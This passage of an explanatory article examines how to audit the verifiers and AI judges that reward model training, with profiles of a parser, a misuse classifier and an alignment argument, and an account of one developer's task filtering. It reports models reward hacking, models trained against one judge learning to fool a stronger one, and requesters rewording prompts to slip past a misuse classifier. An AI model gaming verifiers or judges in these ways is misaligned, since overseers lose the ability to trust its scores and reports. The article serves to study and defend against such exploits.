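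But a discount requires a reasonable estimate of the exploit's success rate, and a few failed attacks aren't enough to provide one. So a gate is the better default for training, especially if the same exploit could earn a reward on many tasks. A discount makes more sense when an exploit works on only one task or when the solver makes few attempts. A person who asks an ordinary solver for one answer should rely mainly on the ordinary error rate. In the constructed example, that person would use a precision of 0.87 on the intended task instead of 0.55.

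A task that passes the gate still needs a list of its unchecked requirements. Most attackers try to pass the verifier without doing the task, so their attempts won't reveal answers that complete the task but also do something harmful. None of the verifier audits Abrich reviewed checked whether a successful run had also changed data outside the task.

### Three safety tasks

The following illustrative profiles describe a parser (a program that reads files in a certain format) with a machine-checked proof, a classifier that detects attempts to misuse an AI system, and a written argument about alignment.

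| | Verified parser | Misuse classifier | Alignment argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Read valid files correctly and reject all others safely | Catch harmful requests in real use without blocking harmless ones | Establish that a training method won't produce a deceptive model |
| Verifier | Proof checker | Error rates on a labelled test set | AI judge with a rubric |
| Ordinary false positives | Very rare for the formal statement, unknown for the intended task until experts review the specification | Depend on how closely the test set resembles real requests | Unknown |
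| Unchecked requirements | Speed, memory use, the compiler and other supporting software | New kinds of misuse, disguised requests | Whether the premises hold for real models, and any objection missing from the rubric |
| Under search | An attacker needs a bug in the checker or a gap in the specification | Developers can overfit the test set, and attackers can reword requests | Training may favour persuasive errors |
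| Reasonable use | Training and acceptance, after a review of the specification | Comparing classifiers on known kinds of misuse | Choosing which drafts experts read first |

The parser has the strongest verifier, but the parser's weak point is its specification. Gupta and Joshi cite a system with 84.5% precision that translates mathematical answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. A parser's specification is a different kind of statement, so this figure doesn't directly apply to it.

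For the misuse classifier, the verdict takes little effort to produce, is repeatable, and can be recomputed by anyone, but it applies only to the test set. Suppose a company used judge A from the first table to screen requests, and one request in 1,000 was harmful. With the same error rates, only about one flag in 190 would be correct, compared with one in three on the test set. The error rates would probably also change, since people trying to misuse the system can keep rewording their requests until one gets through. The company would need a separate attack test to measure that change.

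The alignment argument has no answer key, and experts may disagree about whether it is sound. Auditors could plant known flaws in good arguments and count how many the judge detects, but this wouldn't measure its response to mistakes that nobody has recognised. AI judges may also be unreliable on difficult material. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which 18 judges assessed the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected) ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

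A second judge may not help if a model has trained against the first. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on one reasoning judge's verdicts that also learned to fool the stronger judge researchers used as the standard. One reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark this way. Several judges could rate an alignment argument from such a model highly even if it is wrong.

All three verifiers might agree with their reference 95% of the time on some audit set. Ranking the tasks by agreement rate would then leave out most of what a developer needs to know about them.

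### Showing uncertainty

A profile should include the counts used to calculate each rate. If the 3% FPR in the constructed example came from 3 accepted answers out of 100 wrong ones, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 8.5%. Precision on the checked requirements could then be between 0.92 and 0.99. With 30 out of 1,000, that range would narrow to between 0.96 and 0.98. These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the FPR and assume that the audited answers are independent.

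Some entries have no meaningful rate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers on automatically generated answers, reports "N/A" when a denominator is zero. For instance, a set with no correct answers can't show how often the verifier rejects correct answers. The paper also stresses that an FPR of zero applies only to the answers it generated. Similarly, if nobody has checked how often accepted answers break an unchecked requirement, the entry should read "unknown". Leaving it out would mean assuming that this never happens, which in the example would turn 0.87 into 0.97.

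Intervals don't account for mistakes in the reference labels. Wan and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report how often the labelers are wrong. When experts disagree about some answers, auditors can calculate the score twice, once counting the disputed answers as right and once as wrong.

The audit itself may be too weak to reveal a problem, so *Veritas* requires each set of test answers to meet several conditions before using it to judge a verifier. The official verifier must accept the reference solution, and the set must include both answers it accepts and answers it rejects. When the researchers delete one check from the verifier, at least one answer in the set must expose the deletion. Finally, every verdict must stay the same across three runs.

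### How developers already filter tasks

Reflection's filtering for Beam used many of these ideas. It started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million of the hardest and best. Reflection defines a high-quality task as one with no noise in its rewards. No finite audit can confirm that a task meets this standard.

For command-line tasks, the company lists three properties of a good verifier: it imposes no unstated requirements, checks every stated one, and resists manipulation. These correspond roughly to completeness, coverage and exploitability. The list has no separate item for ordinary soundness, which avoids the double counting described above.

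Reflection filtered its tasks in stages. A script with the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn no reward in all five. AI judges then compared the instructions with the tests. Next, an adversarial agent with a catalogue of known exploits tried to pass each task with an inadequate solution, and Reflection removed every task on which it succeeded. Reflection could use these filters as a gate because it had so many tasks.

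For software tasks, one AI judge listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail. It also tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass the tests, using only information available to the solver. A second judge looked for tests that reject reasonable solutions. Where practical, it wrote an alternative solution and ran it to demonstrate the error.

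In mathematics and science, Reflection removed questions that a model could answer by guessing, such as yes/no questions and those with unusually common answers like 0 or 1. It also removed questions that require a proof or a written explanation, because they need a more sophisticated verifier.

Filtering continued during training. When the model passed a software or command-line task, another judge checked for signs of reward hacking and cancelled the correctness reward if it found any. Reflection updated that judge's instructions as new exploits appeared and removed some of the affected tasks. The original filters had evidently missed some exploits, even though they used an adversarial agent.

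*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that filtering tasks improves the trained model. A model trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from an unfiltered collection had clearly lower average benchmark scores than the paper's own model. Some of the unfiltered tasks rewarded agents for using leaked answers, while others gave no reward for correct work because the reference answer was wrong. The comparison can't show how much either problem, or other differences between the two sets of tasks, contributed to the lower scores.

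Filtering also changes what a model practises. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve in a set number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. Removing these tasks, along with proofs and explanations, shifts training towards problems that current models can sometimes solve and simple verifiers can check, and would exclude the alignment argument however important it was.
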